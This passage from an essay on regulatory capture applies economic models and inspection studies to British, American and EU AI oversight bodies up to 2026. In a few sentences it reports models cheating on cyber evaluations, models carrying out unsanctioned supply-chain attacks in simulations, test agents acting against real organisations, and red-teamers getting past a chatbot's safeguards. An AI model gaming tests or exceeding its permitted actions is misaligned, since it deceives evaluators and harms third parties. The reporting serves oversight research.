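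The second case is probably closer to how governments work. In the World Bank working paper *Politics, transaction costs, and the design of regulatory institutions*, Estache and Martimort describe government as having a limited ability to commit itself and as made up of many separate bodies, each with its own constituency and regulatory tools. Congress, for example, rewrote the ICC's powers in 1906, 1920, 1935, 1940 and 1980. A railroad in 1910 could hardly have relied on the statute then in force to predict the commission's discretion in 1930.

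### Rigid rules and captured agencies

Bernstein treated settled procedures and passivity as symptoms of old age. In Martimort's repeated bargain, however, an old agency may follow narrow rules, even where judgement would produce better results, because its legislature has defended it well against capture. Rigidity alone is therefore poor evidence that an agency serves its industry.

The two readings differ on who gains over time. If narrow rules are a defence against capture, firms should profit less from the regulator's choices as the agency ages, and they should ask for more flexibility. If the industry has captured the agency, its profit from those choices should hold steady or grow. The ICC's treatment of truckers and railroads fits capture better, since an agency with narrow discretion could not have applied different rules to the two for long.

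Most agencies leave a less clear record, partly because successful prevention is hard to see. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the regulator never takes a side payment, but the threat of one still affects prices, rewards and incentives. They suspect that visible attempts at capture are only the "tip of the iceberg" and that the rules governments adopt to prevent collusion are the larger, hidden part. If so, a low number of bribery cases would not mean that the fear of capture has had little effect on regulation.

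The model also complicates the case for removing old rules through sunset reviews. Some restrictions are leftovers, like the old alcohol laws in Texas. Others may limit what a firm could gain from a friendly official, and removing them would restore that potential gain. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to ask what a regulator could do for a particular firm without the rule.

### What the models assume and leave out

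The conclusions of these models depend on their assumptions. Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress maximises the welfare of everyone concerned, which they call "clearly an oversimplification", since interest groups influence members of Congress as well. They suggest another reading, in which the "agency" stands for a regulator together with the congressional committee that oversees it, and "Congress" stands for the other members. That brings the model closer to Weingast's account of a committee that steers an agency after the public has lost interest. It also means that committee members may help write the charter that is supposed to restrain them.

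The regulators in these models respond to rewards and have no cause of their own, so they lack Bernstein's "aggressive, crusading spirit". In the illustration, a young agency differs from an old one only in having wider discretion. The models therefore don't explain why an agency's zeal would change with age, but the illustration suggests that a legislature might reasonably trust a new agency with broad powers even if its staff were no more dedicated than anyone else's.

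The outcome of the repeated bargain depends on what each side expects. The largest credible payment is 82, but if each side expects the other to cheat, they will make no deal, however patient they are. The ceiling also assumes that both sides expect every later bargain to go through. If a legislature could guarantee to outbid the company in all later years, the company would have no reason to keep its word now, and the legislature would not need to offer any reward in the first year. Legislatures can rarely give such a guarantee, and a formula that assumes they will just match the ceiling every year is a simplification.

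The illustration also assumes that the industry and the people in it never change. Any risk that the relationship will end works like a lower discount factor, because a payoff that may never arrive is worth less today. If there were a 20% chance each year that the company would fail, or that a new technology would make its regulation irrelevant, a discount factor of 0.9 would in effect be 0.72, and the largest credible payment on a stake of 100 would fall from 82 to 56. By this reasoning, collusion should be easiest in stable industries with a few long-lived firms, such as railroads or electricity supply, and harder where firms come and go. Moving officials between posts would also make collusion harder, but only if their successors did not take over the understanding with the firm.

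Martimort considers a single interest group. Laffont and Tirole's work on several groups shows that adding a rival does not always weaken the first, because both may want the legislature to stay uninformed. The illustration also treats the reward as a secret payment, so it leaves out the visible later jobs that De Chiara and Schwarz studied.

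## Later models and field evidence on repeated dealings, 2000 to 2026

In Martimort's model, the regulator lasts as long as the firm, so each side remembers whether the other kept its word. Real officials leave, so a firm that wants lasting leniency has to win over their successors too. Later economists asked how a bargain could survive this turnover and whether firms need one at all. Researchers used records of individual inspections to test whether inspectors are more lenient with firms they already know.

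### Why a visible job works better than a hidden bribe

De Chiara and Schwarz built a model in which the firm lasts indefinitely but each official, whom they call an expert, serves for only one period. Every period follows the same steps:

1. The firm wants approval for a product that would earn it 20. Half of all products are unsafe and would cost the public 30.
2. An expert at the agency examines the product. If it is unsafe, the expert finds evidence of this. One time in five the expert could hide the evidence, at a personal cost of 0.5. Experts cannot forge evidence.
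3. The legislature approves the product unless the expert reports evidence against it.
4. The expert leaves the agency, and the firm can offer a job at any salary.

In ten average periods, according to the paper's charts, five products are unsafe and the expert could hide the evidence on one of them, so leniency is worth 20 to the firm. The firm doesn't know which experts hid evidence and which found none, so to keep its promise it has to pay a premium to all six who report none. With a discount factor of 0.9, the largest premium it will keep paying is about 2.8, well above the 0.5 needed to persuade an expert to hide evidence. If the discount factor is below about 0.23, the firm cannot credibly promise even 0.5.

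A firm cannot use secret bribes the way it can use jobs. The next expert can see what the last one reported but not whether the firm paid, so a firm that withholds the money loses no credibility with later experts. Each expert expects this and reports honestly. Paying in advance also fails, because an expert who already has the money gains nothing by hiding evidence. Experts could solve the problem by telling their successors whether the firm paid, but only if sending the message had no downside for them, and the message might leak to the press. Moving officials between posts is therefore a better defence against bribes than against jobs.

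Nobody has to propose a deal either. An expert can see where lenient predecessors now work and infer that leniency leads to industry jobs. De Chiara and Schwarz describe this as an industry norm. Whistleblower protection and close scrutiny of meetings do little to prevent it, since there may be no conversation to report. The firm can also tell a court that it hired the former official for their skill, which may be partly true.

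A legislature could ban former officials from working in the industry, but the industry would then lose their expertise. De Chiara and Schwarz propose a conditional ban, under which only officials who reported evidence against the firm may join the industry. The table applies their formulas to the numbers above, assuming a discount factor of 0.9 and that each unit the legislature pays in bonuses costs the economy one extra unit.

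| Policy | Benefit to society per period if an expert is worth 1 to the firm | If an expert is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all experts from the industry | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Ban only experts who reported no evidence | 10.50 | 11.50 |
| No ban, but a bonus for reporting evidence | 9.84 | 11.84 |
| No ban and no bonus, so the firm captures experts | 9.95 | 11.95 |

In the model, the conditional ban is always better than the blanket one, because the firm can still hire the half of experts who reported evidence, and those jobs cannot be a reward for leniency. But when expertise is very valuable, the best policy is to tolerate capture, because keeping half the experts out of the industry then harms society more than the occasional unsafe product does.

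US procurement law already has a rule of this kind. Officials who award a contract above a set value cannot accept pay from that contractor for a time afterwards. De Chiara and Schwarz suggest similar rules for patent examiners and for outside experts who advise the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new medicines. The rule needs a clear line between favourable and unfavourable decisions, which is hard to draw for a prosecutor who settles for a moderate fine. Firms also need a way to appeal, or an official could threaten them with false evidence. A firm that wants to hire experts might also neglect safety, because more bad reports would give it more people to hire.

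Some evidence suggests that firms use jobs in this way. De Chiara and Schwarz cite a 2018 study by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, who found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. Other researchers later cited those patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had applied a lower standard. The favouritism was weaker when outside events such as recessions made a job offer less likely, which is hard to explain if the examiners simply admired the firms they later joined. But the prospect of a job can also make officials stricter. Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined law firms had, if anything, tended to pursue cases more aggressively, although those who took jobs in Washington had been laxer.

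The premium in this model is the same in every period, so the model describes capture without a life cycle. One could add a life cycle, which De Chiara and Schwarz did not do, by assuming that a new agency has no former officials whose careers newcomers can study, so that the norm takes some years to form.

### Capture without a bargain

Agrell and Gautier (2010), in *A theory of soft capture*, describe how a firm can influence a regulator without rewarding anyone. The regulator must find out whether the firm's costs are high or low. Doing a proper study takes effort, and the firm offers a less accurate one for free. The legislature can see that it has received a study but not who produced it or how good it is, so it pays the regulator the same either way. The regulator passes on the firm's study and saves the effort, and the firm profits because the legislature knows less about its costs.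 Neither side has promised anything, so the arrangement would work even if they dealt with each other only once.

The firm offers its study only because the regulator might otherwise do a better one. If the legislature stopped paying for studies, the regulator would have no reason to produce any, and the firm would stop supplying its own.

It can be expensive for a legislature to get a regulator to do its own study. Suppose that study costs 1 and is right 90% of the time, while the firm's is right 80% of the time. The legislature could pay a bonus whenever the study proves right, which it can later tell from the firm's choice of contract. Doing its own study instead of using the firm's raises the regulator's chance of a bonus by only ten percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 10, and the legislature pays 9 on average for work that costs 1. If the firm's study were right only 60%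 of the time, a bonus of about 3.3 would be enough, at an average cost of 3. A firm can therefore make independent work too expensive to encourage by supplying fairly good information. The legislature may then do best to accept the firm's study and allow for its weaknesses.

Expert staff are still worth having in this situation, because the better the regulator's own study would be, the more accurate the firm's study has to be to dissuade the regulator from doing its own.

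Agrell and Gautier illustrate the idea with real cases, which make it plausible but do not test it. When the Occupational Safety and Health Administration limited workers' exposure to vinyl chloride in 1974, it relied on industry consultants who put the cost of compliance at $1 billion. Firms spent between $228 million and $278 million. In Sweden, the government asked the electricity regulator for rules on the quality of service. In 2001 the regulator endorsed a voluntary scheme that the industry's association had written. Parliament pressed it again for rules of its own, but its 2005 proposal kept the scheme's structure and payment amounts.

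The American agency was only a few years old at the time, and Sweden had opened its electricity market only in 1996. Soft capture depends on what a study costs and how well the firm informs the regulator, and neither necessarily changes as an agency ages. A young agency with a small staff and tight deadlines may even be more vulnerable than an older one.

### Do returning inspectors report fewer faults?

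When an inspector reports fewer violations on a second visit, the inspector may have grown lenient, been tired, or learned which faults matter and stopped writing up the rest. The firm may also have repaired what the first visit found.

In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2018) studied restaurant inspections in Florida, where sometimes the same inspector returned and sometimes a new one came. After adjusting for differences in strictness between inspectors, they found that a new inspector reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. Repairs cannot explain this, because they would have lowered the newcomer's count too. Jin and Lee think inspectors probably pay closer attention on a first visit, so the lower counts on repeat visits would reflect inattention rather than favours to restaurants.

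Tiredness does affect inspectors. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* describes a Harvard Business School study in which the average number of violations fell by 3.2% with each additional inspection in a day. At that rate, an inspector would report about 12% fewer violations on the fifth visit than on the first, a gap nearly as large as the one in Florida. But tiredness could explain Jin and Lee's result only if inspectors regularly left familiar restaurants until late in the day. Inspectors may also learn what matters, and this explanation is harder to rule out. An inspector who ignores a cracked tile but checks the refrigerator carefully would also report fewer violations, and the public would lose little.

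Private auditors show a smaller effect. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, examined 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One company conducted the audits between 2004 and 2009 to check whether suppliers met their buyers' labour and safety codes. When the team included someone who had audited the factory before, it reported 4% fewer violations, or 6.2 instead of the average 6.5. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it probably did not send familiar auditors to better factories on purpose.

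Short and colleagues separately measured the effect of successive audits, regardless of who carried them out. Compared with a factory's first audit, the second found 0.9 fewer violations on average, and the fourth found 2.8 fewer. Most of this decline presumably came from repairs. Anyone who compared early and late audits without this correction would have mistaken the factories' progress for auditors' leniency.

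When the supplier or its agent paid for an audit, it found 8% fewer violations than when the brand paid, about twice the 4% reduction associated with returning auditors. Teams with longer service at the auditing company found more violations, although each extra year added less, so experience of the job and familiarity with one factory had opposite effects. A rule that moves auditors to different factories keeps the experience that a rule ending their careers early would lose. Short and colleagues could not tell why returning auditors reported fewer violations, and the auditors they studied worked for a private company, not a government.

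### When the outcome is a recall

Counts of violations cannot show whether a returning inspector is missing anything important, so George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah looked at product recalls. They linked 4,767 FDA inspections of medical device plants over seven years to 2,863 later recalls. INFORMS, the research society that published the study, reports in its summary, *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), that the risk of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant and 57% higher after a third. Inspection results predicted later recalls well only when the investigator was new to the plant.

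The recall finding is the strongest evidence that familiarity between investigators and plants harms the public. Recalls should fall if plants fix their problems or if investigators learn which problems matter. Ball told Cutting Tool Engineering, a trade magazine, that he preferred recalls to violation counts as a measure because recalls are "hard to manipulate". Siemsen suggested that plants relax their standards when they know the investigator.

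The figure for third visits is less certain than that for second visits. The appendix to the study, *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, lists 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits, but only 171 third visits and 114 later ones. Plants that see the same investigator repeatedly may also differ from the others, for instance because they are remote and few investigators live nearby. Ball and his co-authors estimated that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, a fifth of the total, and would cost the FDA an extra $800,000 in travel. If that is right, each recall avoided would cost about $8,000.

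### Bank examiners

US law requires federal and state supervisors to take turns examining certain state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2012), Amit Seru and co-authors found that federal supervisors downgraded these banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. Differences between banks cannot explain the gap, because both supervisors examined the same banks and the banks could not choose who came next. Capture by local industry and the characteristics of the supervisors' staff each explained part of it. States with more lenient supervision also had more bank failures. The study compares two kinds of agency, so it shows that an agency's design matters, but not whether its age or the examiners' familiarity with a bank does.

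Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Experts?*, found that the examiner's identity helped to predict a bank's rating, even after they accounted for the bank's condition. This can bias studies of whether familiarity makes examiners more lenient. If lenient examiners stay with the same banks longer, returning examiners will look more lenient even if no examiner becomes more lenient over time.

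Familiarity can also be useful. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, studied 25,245 Federal Reserve examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies, the firms that own banks, from 2005 to 2023. They predicted each rating from earlier ratings, financial data and market data, which accounted for 70% to 80% of the variation. Examiners who visited in person departed from the prediction by 0.027 of a grade more than those who worked remotely (12% of the average departure). Examiners based at least 50 miles away stayed 0.033 of a grade closer to it (15%).

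Beyhaghi and colleagues conclude that nearby examiners learn things that are not in the public data. In-person visits made a difference mainly at banks without publicly traded shares, where outsiders know least. This fits their explanation better than friendship or grudges, which could also produce larger departures, since the measure covers departures in both directions. When an examiner gave a rating one grade worse than predicted, the bank's assets fell by 5.9%. Keeping examiners at a distance to prevent capture would therefore lose some information.

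Supervisors have adopted rotation anyway. According to GAO, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits and supervises about 3,300 institutions, lists regulatory capture among its risks and the rotation of lead examiners among 11 safeguards. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports that GAO later urged the corporation to rotate case managers as well. Several examiners had described managers who overrode their assessments of a bank without consulting the examination team.

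### Acquaintance between people and the age of an agency

These studies measure the effects of repeated meetings between the same people, whereas the life-cycle theory is about the aging of whole agencies. An agency keeps aging as its staff changes, but acquaintance starts again with each new inspector. If a new agency replaces a fifth of its inspectors each year, and a new inspector reports 15% more violations than a returning one, roughly as in Florida, then four-fifths of its inspectors are returning in the second year, and it reports about 10% fewer violations than in its first. The share of returning inspectors then stays at four-fifths, so this effect causes no further decline. If leniency grew with every visit, the decline would last longer, but it would still level off because inspectors would stay about five years on average, however old the agency became.

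Familiarity could therefore make an agency softer in its first few years, but it cannot explain why an agency would be softer at 60 years old than at 20 unless staff stay longer as the agency ages or new officials inherit their predecessors' understanding with the firm. The industry norm in De Chiara and Schwarz's model is one way they could inherit it.

Firms can also learn an agency's habits without knowing any of its inspectors. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025) found that US nursing homes reduced their efforts after an inspection and increased them as the next one approached, and that patients' survival followed the same pattern. They estimated that making inspections harder to predict would increase effort as much as inspecting 10% more often. Rotating staff would not solve this problem if new inspectors kept the old timetable. If agencies settle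 into fixed routines as they age, as Bernstein and Downs expected, the problem could worsen, but Gandhi and colleagues did not test that.

A study of a single organisation can hardly separate the effect of age from that of the calendar year, because the two advance together. Short and colleagues controlled for the year of each audit, which also removed any effect of the auditing company's growing older. Beyhaghi and colleagues followed changes over time and found swings rather than a steady drift. The Federal Reserve's ratings were most lenient relative to the prediction during the 2008 financial crisis, at −0.280 of a grade, and strictest in 2014, at +0.080, when the agency was about 100 years old. They became more lenient again before several banks failed in 2023. Some of the leniency during the crisis may reflect delay, because banks' figures were deteriorating faster than examiners could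 revise ratings. The strictest year came after Congress had tightened the law in response to the crisis, as Weingast's political cycles model would predict.

A proper test of the life-cycle theory would need agencies of different ages that oversee similar firms, with records of which official dealt with which firm and for how long. American state regulators come close, since many supervise the same industries under separate laws. Seru and his co-authors found that some state bank supervisors were more lenient than others. Comparing these differences in leniency with each agency's founding date and its staff's length of service would test the theory more directly than Zellner and Weingast did with budgets in the 1970s.

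## AI institutes since 2023 judged by the life-cycle theory

Researchers cannot yet compare AI institutes of different ages, because governments founded them within a few years of one another and the oldest is only three years old. They can check whether the institutes meet the conditions that the theories link to capture. Under these theories, regulators should be easier to influence when public support for strict oversight fades, when they deal repeatedly with the same few firms and depend on them for information, when they may later work for those firms, and when their decisions are worth a lot to the firms.

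### Three bodies and their powers

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the UK's AI Safety Institute at an international summit in November 2023. It grew out of a government taskforce that had started work in April 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in early 2025. It is a directorate of the science department, so ministers can change its remit without passing a law.

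A New York Times report, published in Malaysia by The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, puts the lab's government funding at £360 million and its staff at about 100, drawn from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year. Many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty".

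The institute tests models before release because companies choose to let it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it cannot compel companies to share a model. Its researchers do not learn how companies trained the models. They report the faults they find to the company and publish some of their results, but they cannot delay a release. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

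The American institute began as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 the British institute was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The American institute was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. This is one year's funding, while the British figure appears to be a total, so the gap is smaller than it looks.

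CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Companies often supply models with weakened or no safeguards so that evaluators can see what the models can do. Specialists from other parts of the government may join the tests. Bills in Congress would require testing before release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

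The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of the three with statutory enforcement powers, which come from the AI Act of 2024. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and require changes. The Act also lets the Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Google's parent company. Companies can release a model without the AI Office's approval, but the Office can later restrict its sale or have it withdrawn.

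Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cites a report in which Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and called for at least 160 people to do this work by 2030.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of a ministry | Part of a federal agency | AI Act |
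| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Can demand it since August 2026 |
| Can it hold back a model? | No | No | It can restrict or withdraw one |

### Whether the reform coalition has faded

Bernstein and Weingast expected agencies to drift once the movement that created them broke up. No mass movement campaigned for the British institute. It originated in a 2023 meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told him that AI's abilities were accelerating. The cartel-by-design explanation fits poorly, even though the companies were present at the start, because a regulator that protects established firms needs some way to keep newcomers out, and the institute does not license companies.

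Political interest did seem to weaken in 2025, when both the British and the American bodies dropped the word "safety" from their names. The international network of institutes later dropped it too, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains.

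Interest returned quickly in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention calls for a pause in AI development, and in September the British prime minister committed the government to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. Low interest, a condition for capture, is not currently present in Britain. That could change, since support that grew because of one alarming model may fade if the next few years are quiet.

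### The same few companies, on voluntary terms

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google deal with all three bodies. CAISI has averaged about two evaluations a month since its first agreements, 40 in all, which is far more contact than most factories or restaurants have with their inspectors. Frequent dealings with a small group of firms make an unenforceable bargain easier to keep. The staff turnover implied by a "tour of duty" makes it harder, unless new evaluators adopt their predecessors' understandings with the firms.

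Voluntary access gives companies something they can trade legally and at little expense. If the British institute publishes a report that embarrasses a developer, the developer can share its next model a week later than usual, for three days instead of ten, or not at all. Evaluators who foresee this have a reason to soften their wording even if nobody has proposed a deal. Outsiders would struggle to detect the softening because they see only the published version.

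A threat to refuse access is weaker if companies also benefit from the tests. Xander Davies, who leads the British team that attacks models to find their weaknesses, told the Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and "actually strengthen their system with us". A developer that refused access would lose this free help and might have to explain the refusal to ministers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri nevertheless report that the institute's early access has been under threat.

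Evaluators also have trouble producing information independently of the companies. Britain's AI Security Institute found that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to a July 2026 entry in its *Updates on AISI's work*. Cheating makes test scores harder to interpret, and evaluators who do not know how a company trained its model have fewer ways to check them. In Agrell and Gautier's account of soft capture, a regulator that struggles to produce its own information is tempted to rely on the firm's study.

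The AI Office can demand access, so a company cannot punish it by withholding a model. It still plans to rely mostly on "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, which the European Commission calls a first tool of choice and expects to continue or intensify. Companies that sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice can expect more trust and fewer requests for information. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not. If a company offers commitments during a dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This could settle problems faster than litigation, but it also means a small staff will negotiate repeatedly with the same companies.

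### Evaluators who may join the companies

An evaluator who expects to work for a developer later may be reluctant to offend it, as De Chiara and Schwarz predict in their model of future jobs as rewards. The British institute's staff are especially exposed to this because some have already worked at OpenAI or Google, and most could earn many times their salaries at an AI company. People on a tour of duty also expect to leave.

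The jobs may have the opposite effect on the evaluators who attack models. Davies's team recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Breaking a model's defences is a good way to show skill to future employers, much as aggressive enforcement may have helped securities lawyers who later joined law firms. Evaluators with less visible work, such as wording summaries or choosing which results to publish, have less to gain from being tough.

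Owning shares in the companies is a more direct conflict of interest. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The company's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion in 2026. Ignoring dilution, a £10,000 holding at the first valuation would be worth £2.25 million at the second. Hogarth's sale removed a financial interest that could have outweighed any government salary.

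### How much a finding is worth

The other conditions matter little if companies have nothing to gain from a friendly evaluator. They have little to gain while tests are only advisory, because a developer that receives an unwelcome finding can fix the fault or release the model anyway, and mainly risks bad publicity and the cost of repairs. They have more to gain when a finding can keep a model off the market, and in 2026 the US government moved a long way in that direction.

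On 21 May President Trump abandoned a draft executive order that would reportedly have asked companies to share their most advanced models with the government for up to 90 days. He had reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The order he signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), asked officials to design a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Under one clause, the order cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

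The order assigns these reviews to the Treasury and to the departments that house the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, not to CAISI. These departments consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director. The order provides no new money.

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic had to pull them from the market until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration approved a wider release on 8 July, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts.

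A hypothetical developer shows how this changes the stake. Suppose that a new model earns it $5 million in profit a day:

| What follows from a bad finding | Lost profit |
|---|---|
| The institute tells only the company, which ignores it | None |
| The institute publishes it, and 1% of profit disappears for a year | $18 million |
| The government delays the release for 12 days, as with GPT-5.6 | $60 million |
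| The government removes the model for 19 days, as with Anthropic's | $95 million |

The third figure is an upper limit, since OpenAI's partners were already using GPT-5.6 during the delay. Under the assumptions used earlier to illustrate Martimort's idea, a developer could credibly promise about $78 million of the last sum. Even an institute that only gives advice becomes worth influencing if officials elsewhere act on its reports. If one bad report in ten led to a 19-day removal, softening one would be worth $9.5 million on average.

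For now, the people worth influencing in Washington are mainly the officials in the White House, the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency who can stop a release. CAISI's evaluators matter to the extent that those officials listen to them. The life-cycle theory would therefore predict that companies try to win over the officials before the evaluators.

### Is the American system really licensing?

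Adam Conner wrote the Center for American Progress article and returned to the subject in Lawfare in October. He argues that no single step created a licensing system but the steps together amount to one, because companies have seen what happens to a developer that displeases the government. His think tank criticizes the administration, but others reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", which its author had predicted when Trump signed the order.

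Others had read the order differently. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, written at the think tank CSIS before the export controls, concluded that the administration had little appetite for regulating the AI industry. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argued that a mandatory permit system without plausible statutory backing would fail in court. The June events did not disprove the legal argument, since the Commerce Department used export controls and OpenAI agreed to the government's request. But they show that a government can delay releases without a licensing law.

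The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, and the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for information about it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what remained unknown in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose access because of an American rule, even if the companies wanted to share their models.

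Secrecy makes capture easier to carry out and harder to prove. The ICC published its rates and decisions, so Huntington could show that the commission treated truckers and railroads differently. If the criteria are classified, nobody outside the government can compare how it treats Anthropic and OpenAI. Conner warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps a competitor in which his family had invested. The favouritism would then come from the president, and making the testers more independent would not prevent it.

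### The British institute's critical findings

The British institute's record since July 2026 does not look like that of a captured agency. In September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack during one of the institute's tests.

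On 1 December the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not describe what ordinary users can do. The National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

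The institute has also publicised its own failures. In August it disclosed that AI agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, then resumed most of its work around the start of October after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An agency in the old-age stage of Bernstein's life cycle would be more likely to protect its reputation and routines.

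This is good evidence that the companies had not silenced the institute, but only moderate evidence that it could resist strong pressure. None of these findings stopped a release, so the companies had little reason to fight them. The December result was also less embarrassing because it agreed with OpenAI's own rating of the two models' cyber risk as "Critical". A finding that contradicted a developer's safety claims shortly before a launch would be a harder test.

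The published findings are also a selection. The Times reports that the institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. As with Huntington's evidence on the ICC, nobody can tell how representative the published findings are until someone counts the unpublished ones.

### Changes of government as the rival explanation

Political decisions can explain much of what happened to these bodies without any influence from industry. A Conservative government created the British institute, and the OECD credits the new Labour government with renaming it. When the name changed, the UK government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. In the United States, Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety on his first day back in office. CAISI later renegotiated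 its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the president's AI plan.

The American changes of 2026 also fit this reading. *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that industry had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach, was "reeling" by late June, and in some cases longed for Biden-style regulation. The government had pulled two leading models from the market, which it would not have done if the companies had captured it.

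The strongest evidence for industry influence is the shortening of the review window from 90 days to 30. The lobbying firm BGR writes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Trump rejected the draft hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after objections from David Sacks, his former adviser on AI. Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he is close to the industry, but that does not show that developers asked him to intervene. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, a critic would also have to show that 90 days would have served the public better than 30.

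Changes of government explain the direction of these bodies better than capture does, but the two explanations may become harder to separate. By the logic of Weingast's model, companies that influence an election or a president's advisers could redirect an institute without approaching its staff. Because no statute protects the British institute or CAISI's testing programme, either could change direction within weeks.

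The AI Office is less exposed because changing its powers takes EU legislation. Even so, Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments to the AI Act postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The powers over general-purpose models still took effect on time. If developers of those models had been steering the amendments, they would probably have tried to delay the rules that affected them most.

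### Why three years is too short

These bodies are too young for their records to confirm the life-cycle theory. The changes scholars found at the railroad and airline regulators took decades to appear. The British institute is three years old and should still be in Bernstein's youthful stage, so its critical findings are what the theory predicts. A captured institute would also have been weak evidence for ageing, because it could have served the companies from the start.

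By December 2026, the AI Office had held its enforcement powers for only four months, and the Commission's record with online platforms suggests that so short a period reveals little. The Commission gained powers over large platforms in August 2023 and opened formal proceedings against X within months, but Christoph notes that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. If the AI Office also issues no fines in its first year, it could be timid or merely careful.

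The effects of an institute's age are also impossible to separate from those of other changes. Between 2024 and 2026 the models became much more capable, the evaluators learned how to test them, and governments changed their priorities. If the British institute reports more serious faults in 2026 than in 2024, the models may be more dangerous or the testers more skilled, and either could hide it if the institute were becoming more lenient. Comparing institutes does not solve the problem while they are all about the same age.

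Some effects of familiarity could appear sooner, since evaluators may grow used to a company within a few visits. To detect them, researchers would need to know which evaluators tested which company's models, how long each test lasted, what the evaluators found, how much the institute published and where departing staff went to work. They could then check whether returning evaluators report fewer faults than newcomers testing the same model. The British institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, which gives researchers one early benchmark.

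## Sunset clauses, term limits and redesign for AI institutes

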